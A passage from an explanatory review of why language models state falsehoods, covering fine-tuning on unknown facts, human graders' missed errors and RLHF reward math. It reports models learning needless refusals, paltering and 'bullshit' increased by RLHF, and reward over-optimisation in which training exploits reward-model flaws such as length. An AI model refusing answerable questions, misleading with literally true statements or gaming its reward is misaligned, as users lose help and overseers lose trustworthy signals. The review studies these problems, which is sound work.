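Schulman expected the mismatch to be a particular problem for developers who trained small models on ChatGPT's answers, a cheap and popular method in 2023. A small model stores fewer facts than ChatGPT, so it would learn to answer questions even when it lacked the necessary facts. Goldberg added that the small model might copy ChatGPT's refusals on questions that it could have answered.

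*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested language models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training answers barely covered. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its factual accuracy, and the crowd workers had mistaken that style for competence.

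### Fitting the examples to the model

If the problem is that examples don't match the model's knowledge, a developer can fix it by making them match, but must first measure that knowledge. Repeated questioning works well for short answers, but it takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model more than 15 million times to sort one dataset. For longer answers, a developer would also need a way to compare their contents with a reference.

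Even a good probe misses errors in which a model knows the facts but fails to use them, like those Hu and colleagues found with pairs of similar scientists. They also asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many advised walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 similar everyday questions, models from four developers chose wrongly between 3.6% and 36.4% of the time. Removing unknown facts from the examples would not prevent these mistakes.

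Once the developer has sorted the examples, the simplest step is to drop the unknown ones. This adds no refusals, and it should help beyond the topics in the training set, since the damage from unknown facts also spread to other kinds of question. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta applied this finding in Llama 3 by keeping the training examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

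However, a developer can be too strict when sorting examples by how well the model knows them. Training only on highly known facts gave a peak accuracy of 40.5%, while training on maybe-known facts gave 43.6% and also taught the model to recall things it was less sure of. Stopping training early avoids most of the damage without any sorting, but the best stopping point may differ between tasks. Neither method teaches a model to admit that it doesn't know.

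To teach that, the developer can keep the unknown questions and change their answers. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's own answers with the reference answers and trains the model to express uncertainty where the two disagree. Gekhman and colleagues tried a plain version of the idea on a training set in which half the facts were unknown, replacing the answers to those questions with "I don't know". Their figures imply the following results per 100 test questions:

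| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, best stopping point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, best stopping point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Original answers, 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the best stopping point, the new labels removed about 35 wrong answers and about seven right ones. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. Some of the refusals were needless. Only 33% of the test questions were unknown to the pretrained model, but the fine-tuned model declined 41%, so out of every 100 test questions it declined at least eight that the pretrained model could sometimes answer. Many of these may have been about weakly known facts, on which a guess would usually have been wrong.

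These figures come from the same kinds of questions as the training examples. *R-Tuning* also tested its models on other datasets and reported that the ability to refuse carried over. Goldberg worried that a model might learn a cruder rule, such as declining every question about people, or might say "I don't know" too often in general. Labels that work well for one model may not suit the next, so the developer has to probe each new model again. In the *Solo* example, "I don't know" is the right label only for the older model.

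Relabelling is harder for long answers. A biography may contain ten facts that the model knows and three that it does not, and replacing the whole text with "I don't know" would also remove the ten it knows. Paying people to write biographies that leave out only the facts the model doesn't know would be expensive. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead has the pretrained model write the example answers when an instruction asks for facts, and keeps human answers for other instructions.

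*FLAME* compared example answers written by the pretrained model alone with answers the same model wrote using retrieved documents. The answers written with documents were better informed, but training on them made the final model less factual, probably because the documents introduced facts that were new to it. *FLAME* does not train the model to refuse, so it should cause few needless refusals, but a model's own answers contain its errors.

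Kang and colleagues applied a similar idea to the reward model, which also guesses blindly on unfamiliar material. If the unfamiliar examples in its training data mostly have high scores, it will give high scores to invented facts. They therefore trained one reward model on answers sampled from Llama 2 7B, the model they wanted to improve. Llama's answers about unfamiliar subjects were often wrong, so they mostly had low scores. The researchers trained a second reward model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, many of which were correct but which Llama could not verify.

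In biographies, 47% of the facts were true after supervised fine-tuning alone, 53% after reinforcement learning with the GPT-3.5-trained reward model, and 64% with the Llama-trained one. In film and book summaries, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. The model trained with the more cautious rewards stated at least as many true facts as the supervised model and far fewer false ones.

Kang and colleagues compared a supervised model with another that gave vaguer answers on unfamiliar subjects instead of refusing. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television show with puppets, the supervised model invented a yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy. The other model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is closer but still partly wrong. The researchers trained their models for particular tasks, such as writing biographies, and left open whether the gains would extend to general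 use.

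## Which errors human graders miss, and why

People who check a model's answers without special help miss many of the errors, and an answer with a missed error can earn as much reward in training as a correct one. To measure how many errors people miss, some researchers ask them to find the flaws in an answer, which is close to what graders do in training. Others give people wrong advice from an AI and record whether they follow it.

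### How often people miss errors

Even with unlimited time, people overlook most well-hidden flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), researchers at OpenAI asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a story or article of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Other labelers had deliberately written some of the summaries to contain a flaw that was hard to detect. The researchers told the labelers looking for flaws to take enough time to cover every possible criticism in at least 90% of cases. These labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time, with a standard error of five percentage points.

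The writers of those summaries were trying to deceive, so the figure may not hold for a model's ordinary mistakes. On model-written summaries, the labelers reported a flaw in 54% of cases and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Labelers who also saw AI-written criticisms reported flaws in 78% of cases, so the unaided labelers probably missed many. Some of the reported flaws weren't real, though. When the writers of the misleading summaries reviewed the unaided labelers' criticisms, they accepted only 73% as valid.

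Many of the flaws were omissions or misreadings rather than invented facts. One story in the data describes a quiet king who does all the work himself and is identified in its last words as "Minecraft Steve". A model's summary set the story in a medieval kingdom and left out that it took place in a video game. A labeler who skimmed the story could easily have accepted the summary.

Programmers did better, with tools to help them. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) tested 12 people with programming experience, 11 of them students. Each had 20 minutes to judge answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. For each question, they saw one answer from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and one from a human. They could search the web and run the code, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They failed to recognise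 39% of the wrong answers.

The participants also said which of the two answers they preferred. They chose ChatGPT's 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they chose were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions (62.5%) wrongly, so if the participants covered all eight equally often, they preferred its answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right. With only 56 pairs of ratings, that difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the preferences favoured ChatGPT's correct answers.

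People also accept wrong answers when they are trying to solve a problem themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people worked on seven short puzzles, and two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and give confident wrong answers to others. When participants consulted it, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

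People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when its answer was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They were also more confident overall, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants chose when to consult the chatbot and may have done so mostly when they were stuck, so they might have followed fewer wrong answers if they had seen the chatbot's answer to every puzzle.

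Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

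In the second experiment, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. So some people got questions wrong that they would have got right without the AI. A grader who reacted the same way would approve an answer they would otherwise have marked as uncertain.

### Checking costs more than reading

A grader can read an answer in a minute or two, but checking it may take much longer. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, researchers checked 517 ChatGPT answers against accepted human answers, documentation and other sources. They found errors in 52% of them. This took about 216 person-hours, or 25 minutes per answer. The study's 12 participants got through an average of five questions with two answers each, which left them about two minutes per answer.

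Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons, each between two answers. Graders would need about 6,700 hours at two minutes per answer, or about 83,000 hours at 25 minutes.

The effort needed to find an error also depends on the kind of error. Only 2% of the code errors the researchers found were syntax errors, which show up as soon as someone tries to run the code. Another 48% were logic errors, and 39% came from misusing existing functions or libraries. Code with a logic error may appear to work until someone tries an input that exposes it. All 12 participants tested some code, but they often missed errors when checking required running a program or reading long documentation.

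Omissions take a lot of work to find. A labeler can check a sentence in a summary by finding the matching passage, but has to read the whole text to be sure that the summary leaves out nothing important. Saunders and colleagues told their labelers to read only as much as they needed to write their criticisms, which may have led some to stop too soon.

Longer answers are even harder to check. For *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues asked four chatbots the same questions and had three academics in communication science evaluate the answers. On a question about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Google's Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Mistral's Le Chat wrote 386. The evaluators found the detailed scoring so demanding that the researchers cut the questions from ten to seven and then to six, and replaced the scales with a simpler list of possible problems.

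### Fluency, confidence and length

A grader who can't check everything has to rely on how the answer reads, such as whether it is clear, confident and thorough. These signs are often useful when a person wrote the answer, since people who know a subject tend to explain it well. But a language model can write fluently about subjects it has no information on.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested the effect of tone by generating answers that varied in assertiveness. Assertive wording distorted annotators' judgements of errors, making answers appear to contain fewer factual mistakes. Annotators also preferred the more assertive answers. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. Training a model on overall preferences would therefore penalise false statements less than the annotators' own lists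 of errors would justify.

Tone can influence people before they have seen an answer. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Each person saw 60 difficult geography questions, half in English, with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. When the opening was confident, people relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

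The researchers also compared how confident GPT-4o sounded with how often it was right on a standard multiple-choice exam. It was only slightly more accurate when it used confident wording, and two models from Meta were no more accurate. The confident tone that persuaded people was therefore a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese.

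Rathi and colleagues multiplied these error rates by the rates of reliance and estimated that a person would rely on a wrong answer in 7.5% of confident English replies and 11.7% of Japanese ones. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which had to be true in the experiment because the answers were hidden. Real readers can sometimes see that an answer is wrong, so the estimates are probably too high for easy questions.

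Adding cautious phrases does not fully solve the problem. Models expressed uncertainty more often in Japanese than in English, but the same people were more willing to rely on an uncertain reply when it was in Japanese. People relied most on replies with plain openings such as "The answer is", which express no special certainty. Models usually write this way unless asked to express their confidence.

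Oliveira and colleagues report that their evaluators often took a long answer or many references as a sign of quality, whether or not the references were relevant. One evaluator complained that the chatbot named only one public health problem that had marred the 2024 Olympic Games, although the question asked for only one. The researchers also cite earlier work in which longer answers increased people's trust even when the answers were less accurate.

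In the last round, Oliveira and colleagues asked the chatbots about things that did not exist. Gemini described the results of an invented summit on AI and democracy in Brussels and supported them with credible references on related subjects. When asked about an invented UNESCO charter on AI in education, Gemini correctly replied that it did not exist, but then listed changes in the field as though they answered the question. None of the evaluators reported the problem, although they knew the purpose of the experiment.

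The study had only three evaluators, all from the research team, so it can show that such mistakes happen but not how common they are. The programmers gave similar reasons for their mistakes. Seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's logical explanations and complete, readable solutions had made them believe wrong answers.

### Prior belief

People have little reason to check an answer that agrees with what they already think. Shaw and Nave used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents. The correct answer is five cents, because if the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

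The chatbot's wrong answers in the experiment were always the tempting ones, each with a short explanation. Someone who had already thought of ten cents would have seen the chatbot give the same answer and argue for it. Because all the wrong answers were tempting, the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot agreeing with a person's first answer from a general readiness to defer to it.

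The film questions show that people can follow wrong advice even without a strong belief of their own. Participants who had the AI followed its advice. Those without it reported confidence of only 30 out of 100, so most of them can't have held firm views about the details.

Graders who believe a common misconception also reject true answers that contradict it. A grader who believes that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis will accept an answer that repeats the claim and mark down one that denies it. More time would help only if something prompted the grader to look up the claim. Graders who receive arguments from an AI may also look for support for what they already believe.

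### Missing expertise

Graders cannot detect some errors without the relevant knowledge. A lawyer might notice that a cited case belongs to the wrong court, while a general reader would see only a normal citation. But there is surprisingly little evidence that expertise improves detection.

Six of the 12 programmers blamed a lack of expertise for the errors they had missed. But the researchers found no significant relationship between participants' familiarity with a topic and whether they overlooked wrong answers. A sample this small could easily hide a real effect, and the participants rated their own familiarity. Participants may also have made some useful checks because they were unfamiliar with a topic, since seven said they searched for terms and concepts they didn't recognise. An error about a familiar function would not have triggered such a search.

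A lack of expertise can't explain most of the flaws that labelers missed in summaries either, because everything they needed was in the text. Knowledge matters more for questions such as whether a drug is safe for a particular patient, since a grader who doesn't know which facts to check can't make good use of extra time. None of these experiments compared specialists with non-specialists on such questions.

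Shaw and Nave found clearer differences related to reasoning ability and trust. In their first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. These are correlations, so they don't show that training graders to be less trusting would have an equally large effect.

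### Errors that graders share

Developers often have several people grade the same answer and take the majority verdict. This removes mistakes that individual graders make at random, but not those that most graders make for the same reason.

Taking a majority vote among graders makes them less likely to accept a wrong answer if most people would notice the error, but more likely to accept it if most would not. Suppose each grader independently has a 40% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer. A majority of five graders will accept it 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time. If the answer is more convincing and each grader has a 70% chance of accepting it, a majority of five will accept it 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 will accept it 98% of the time.

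The average rate at which graders miss errors doesn't show whether a majority vote would help. If graders miss 40% of errors on average, each error might fool about 40% of graders, and voting would help. But 40% of the errors might instead fool almost every grader and the rest almost none, and then the majority would still miss that 40% however many graders voted.

Graders are likely to make many of the same mistakes because they see the same confident wording and list of references, work under the same time limit, and may have learned the same misconceptions. In *Plausibility as Failure*, all three evaluators overlooked the speculative answer about the invented charter. But they sometimes disagreed widely. When a chatbot planned a train journey without giving an actual timetable, one evaluator gave it the lowest score for relevance, another the middle score, and the third the highest.

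Graders can therefore agree closely and still be wrong. To find the errors they share, a developer has to compare their verdicts with gold labels, which are the best available judgements of what is correct. Those labels have to come from a more reliable method than the one being tested.

### How review changes the errors that remain

Human review can remove most of the errors from a set of answers, but the errors that remain can be much harder to find. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 700 are correct, 200 are obviously wrong and 100 are wrong but plausible. If reviewers reject 90% of the obvious errors, 40% of the plausible ones and 5% of the correct answers, 80 errors remain, of which 60 are plausible.

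The table gives the expected results if one reviewer judges each answer, and if five reviewers judge it independently and the majority decides. The calculation treats all answers of the same type as equally likely to be rejected.

| | Before review | After one reviewer | After a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 665 | 699 |
| Obvious errors | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| Plausible errors | 100 | 60 | 68 |
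| Answers left | 1,000 | 745 | 769 |
| Error rate | 30% | 10.7% | 9.1% |
| Plausible share of errors | 33% | 75% | 98% |

With one reviewer, the error rate falls by almost two-thirds, so the review is clearly worthwhile. But the plausible errors rise from a third of all errors to three-quarters. Reviewers let through 60% of the plausible errors and only 10% of the obvious ones, so the ratio between the two becomes six times as large:

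plausible ÷ obvious after review = (100 ÷ 200) × (0.6 ÷ 0.1) = 3

A majority vote of five reviewers rejects almost all obvious errors and accepts nearly all correct answers. It also accepts more plausible errors than a single reviewer does, because most reviewers accept each such error.

The reviewer's false positive rate, like an automatic grader's, rises when errors become more plausible. At first, a single reviewer accepts 80 of the 300 errors, or 27%. If the same reviewer then judged new answers with the same mix of errors as those 80, the rate would be 47.5%.

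The rejected answers could also mislead a developer about the model's errors. The single reviewer catches 180 obvious errors and 40 plausible ones, so 82% of the known errors are obvious. A developer who studied only the known errors might conclude that the model mostly made crude mistakes, although three-quarters of the remaining errors would be plausible.

The rejection rates are invented, but 40% for plausible errors is within the measured range. Labelers found 27% of the planted flaws in summaries, and programmers recognised 61% of ChatGPT's wrong answers. The calculation holds the model fixed, so it can't show whether training on such verdicts also teaches a model to produce more plausible errors. Finding that out requires experiments on models before and after training.

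### What time, feedback and pay change

Giving people very little time clearly makes their answers worse. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. They solved 39% of the puzzles on which they could consult the chatbot, while participants without a time limit solved 52%. The two groups followed wrong advice about equally often, 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. But people under the time limit were less able to find the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. Across the three experiments combined, they did so in only 6% of the cases where they had consulted the chatbot and received wrong advice, about 12 percentage points less often than people without the limit.

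There is less evidence about graders who have hours instead of minutes. Even with unlimited time, labelers did not find most of the planted flaws. In contrast, the two postgraduates who checked HalluHard's automatic judge spent around five minutes on each claim and usually agreed with each other. They checked single claims and could read the cited sources, so the smaller task may explain the difference as much as the time does. A direct test would give people the same answers and vary only how long they had.

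Pay alone has a modest effect. Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants ten cents for each correct answer about films and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The researchers explained the payments only at the start of the second experiment but before every question in the third, which had 843 new participants.

| Experiment | Payment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
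|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second | Ten cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third | Ten cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

Participants with the AI consulted it less often and gave more correct answers when money was involved, but they still did worse than unpaid participants without the AI. If the percentages in the last two columns are shares of all questions, paid participants in the third experiment lost about six cents per question with the AI and half a cent without it, while declining every question would have lost them nothing.

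Combining pay with feedback worked better. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a place in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, still less than half, while participants without pay or feedback rejected 20%. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice, 92% against 88%, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

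The experiment didn't test pay and feedback separately, so it can't show how much each contributed. This matters because developers can easily pay graders, but they can tell a grader that a verdict was wrong only if someone knows the right answer. They can mix questions with known answers into the graders' work, but they can't check verdicts this way on questions where even experts are unsure.

The stakes in medicine or law are far higher than any of these payments, and a professional grader who could lose a contract might be more careful than a volunteer offered ten cents. Most of the participants were answering questions or deciding whether to look something up, rather than grading, and a person whose only task is to find errors may be more alert. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were "a clean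 demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI.

The models are also old or weak by current standards. ChatGPT no longer runs on GPT-3.5. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered their film questions correctly, although all failed on the hardest one. Graders of today's models will see fewer wrong answers to questions like these, but these results don't show what share of the remaining errors they would catch.

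The experiments also made errors unusually common. About half of the chatbot's puzzle answers and nearly all the answers about films were wrong, so a participant who checked had a good chance of finding a mistake. A grader who has just read 20 correct answers in a row has less reason to check the next one. Detection rates could therefore be lower in ordinary grading, even with the same people and the same kinds of error.

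## Turning human preferences into a reward

Errors that graders miss reach the language model through the reward model. The first large trials of RLHF still made models more truthful on most of the measures OpenAI reported. Later studies found that RLHF can also make models less truthful.

### What preference training achieved

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to prompts from a set of 33,000. In the final comparison, they preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should add nothing to a supplied text, such as summarising it, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

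The gains on TruthfulQA are less clear. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvement "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

GPT-3 had gone through neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, so these comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from human preferences. The contractors put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training. OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

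OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports larger gains. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on nine internal tests of factual accuracy that OpenAI designed to provoke errors. GPT-4 was already the stronger model after pretraining, so preference training can't explain the whole gain. On TruthfulQA, however, the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF. The trained model rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. But when asked for the surname of a guitarist and singer named Elvis, the son of an actor, it wrongly chose Presley instead of Perkins. OpenAI did not check whether the data it used after pretraining included TruthfulQA questions.

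On average, RLHF did not change GPT-4's results on multiple-choice exams. This suggests that RLHF added little knowledge and mainly changed which of its available answers the model gave. That would help most on a test like TruthfulQA, where a model may have learned both the myth and the correction.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) also found losses on TruthfulQA. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version fell by an average of 25% across several models, although a chart caption in the paper calls the decrease slight. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the drop. Kang and colleagues' tests on biographies better isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the share of true facts with both of their reward models, but far more with one than with the other.

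*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied whether language models produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", meaning statements made without regard to whether they are true. The researchers built an index of this indifference and distinguished empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. A grader who checks an answer sentence by sentence would find nothing false in paltering. The researchers tested models on 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, and on two other datasets, and report that RLHF made the problem significantly worse.

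### From comparisons to scores

The formulas behind RLHF show how it can move a model towards the truth or away from it. Developers usually assume that graders choose between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If the answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a grader prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

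Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning. Turned around, the formula gives the difference in score that matches an observed preference. If a share *p* of graders prefer A, then

r_A − r_B = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

During training, the reward model receives a penalty of −ln P for each comparison, where P is the probability it gave to the grader's actual choice. If a share *p* of graders prefer one answer to another, the average penalty is lowest when the model predicts that preference with probability *p*. With enough data, the difference between the two answers' scores therefore settles at the value that gives this probability. To collect comparisons quickly, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

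The resulting reward model predicted 72.4% of the choices of the contractors whose rankings it was trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other contractors. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor did. These figures don't measure how often the preferred answer was true.

In the reinforcement learning step, the algorithm looks for answer probabilities π that maximise

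average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ gives the answer probabilities before this step, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from them. The weight β sets the cost of moving. The best possible solution for each prompt is

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where *y* is an answer and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this solution π\*. The quantity to maximise can be rewritten as β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. Real training only approximates this solution, but it shows the direction in which the reward pushes.

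Dividing the solution for A by the solution for B removes Z:

new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β) = old odds × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

### How a small preference becomes a large change

Suppose a model answers a question with a plausible falsehood 20% of the time and with the truth 80% of the time. When graders compare the two answers, 60% prefer the falsehood. The falsehood's reward is then higher than the truth's by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

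With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the falsehood by e^4.05, or about 58. The model gave the false answer 20% of the time before training (odds of 1 to 4) and gives it about 94% of the time afterward (odds of about 14 to 1). The table repeats the calculation for other levels of preference.

| Graders who prefer the falsehood | Difference in reward | Odds multiplied by | Falsehood after training |
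|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 0.017 | 0.4% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 0.13 | 3% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 94% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 | 99.9% |

RLHF can greatly reduce errors that most graders recognise, because training almost eliminates a falsehood that fewer than half of them prefer to the truth. But if slightly more than half prefer the falsehood, training makes it the model's usual answer.

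A heavier penalty would reduce both effects. With a weight of 1, the 60% preference would raise the falsehood's probability only from 20% to 27%. But that weight would also weaken the correction of errors that graders catch, because the penalty applies to every departure from the earlier model.

The formula also suggests why preference training can harm calibration. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives one answer with 60% probability and another with 40%, so that answers it favours this strongly are right about 60% of the time. If the favoured answer's reward is only 0.1 higher and the penalty weight is 0.1, training multiplies its odds by e. Its probability rises to 80%, although such answers are still right only about 60% of the time. This may be why GPT-4 became less calibrated after pretraining, though OpenAI's report doesn't identify the cause.

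### Random and shared mistakes

Random mistakes by graders weaken the reward but don't reverse it. Suppose 90% of attentive graders prefer the truth to a certain falsehood, but 40% of verdicts come from people who click at random. The truth then wins 74% of comparisons (0.6 × 90% plus 0.4 × 50%). Its lead in reward shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but training still favours it. Collecting more comparisons helps, because a small sample might show the falsehood ahead by chance.

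Collecting more comparisons does not correct a mistake that most graders make, just as collecting more votes on a single answer does not. If 60% of graders prefer the falsehood, a sample of 100 comparisons will usually put the figure between 50% and 70%, and a sample of 10,000 will usually put it between 59% and 61%. The larger sample measures the bias more precisely, but the reward still favours the falsehood.

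Shared mistakes also spread to questions no grader has seen. A reward model scores new answers by features that predicted graders' earlier choices, such as the precise citation in the example of the invented court case. Random clicks are unrelated to these features, so they tend to cancel out across thousands of comparisons, but shared mistakes do not.

Casper and colleagues list several reasons why graders may err in the same direction. Companies often pay by the example, which encourages graders to hurry. Some graders may also hand their work to a chatbot. If many use the same one, hundreds of seemingly independent judgements may repeat that chatbot's errors.

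### Over-optimisation

The worked example assumes a reward model that predicts graders perfectly. Real reward models make mistakes of their own, and training can exploit those mistakes. Over-optimisation means training a model so heavily on an imperfect reward that real quality falls while the reward rises.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called its score the gold reward and treated it as the true measure of quality. They used the model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of the results. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and recorded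 both the smaller models' scores and the gold reward.

At first, both scores rose. Later, the smaller reward model's score continued to rise while the gold reward fell. The researchers found this pattern with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If *d* is the square root of the divergence from the original model, the gold reward R followed these curves:

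best-of-*n*: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × ln d)

The constants *a* and *b* differ between reward models and between the two methods. The constant *a* describes the early gain, and *b* describes how quickly the gain wears off. In the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. A developer who watched only the smaller reward model's score would not see the decline.

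Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well for values up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues discuss two reasons for the gap between the scores. The first is noise, since the highest-scoring of many answers often owes part of its score to luck. Under simple assumptions, noise makes the real gain smaller than the score suggests but doesn't turn it into a loss. The second reason, to which they mainly attribute the fall, is that the answers no longer resemble those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The language model can then write answers so long that added length no longer improves them. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers to questions that needed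 short ones.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the verdicts little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same distance from where they started.

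The usual penalty for moving away from the original model did not solve the problem. In these experiments, it affected the gold reward the same way as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that other settings might give a different result. They expected that collecting fresh comparisons during training and updating the reward model would help more. If their formula holds within each round, splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds adds b × d × ln k to the final gold reward, so each doubling of *k* adds the same amount.

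Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on the graders' comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4 judging quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the trained model's distance from the original as a budget, and points out that the best budget must depend on how many comparisons the developer has.

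The experiment by Gao and colleagues leaves out plausible errors. The gold reward model's scores were correct by definition, while real graders sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Gao and colleagues describe this as a further source of over-optimisation and the main limitation of their study. In real RLHF, their curve would show how well the model satisfies its graders. A perfect reward model would keep approval from falling, but the false answer in the worked example would still score higher.

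### What reward models overvalue

Length bias is the easiest to see. The 2024 study of direct methods found that smaller models, and models allowed to change less during training, relied more on simple features such as length. A bias toward confident answers is harder to correct, because a confident tone is appropriate when the answer is right. Annotators reported fewer factual mistakes in assertive answers, and Casper and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident even when they are wrong. Nothing in such judgments trains a reward model to give an honest "I'm not sure" a high score.

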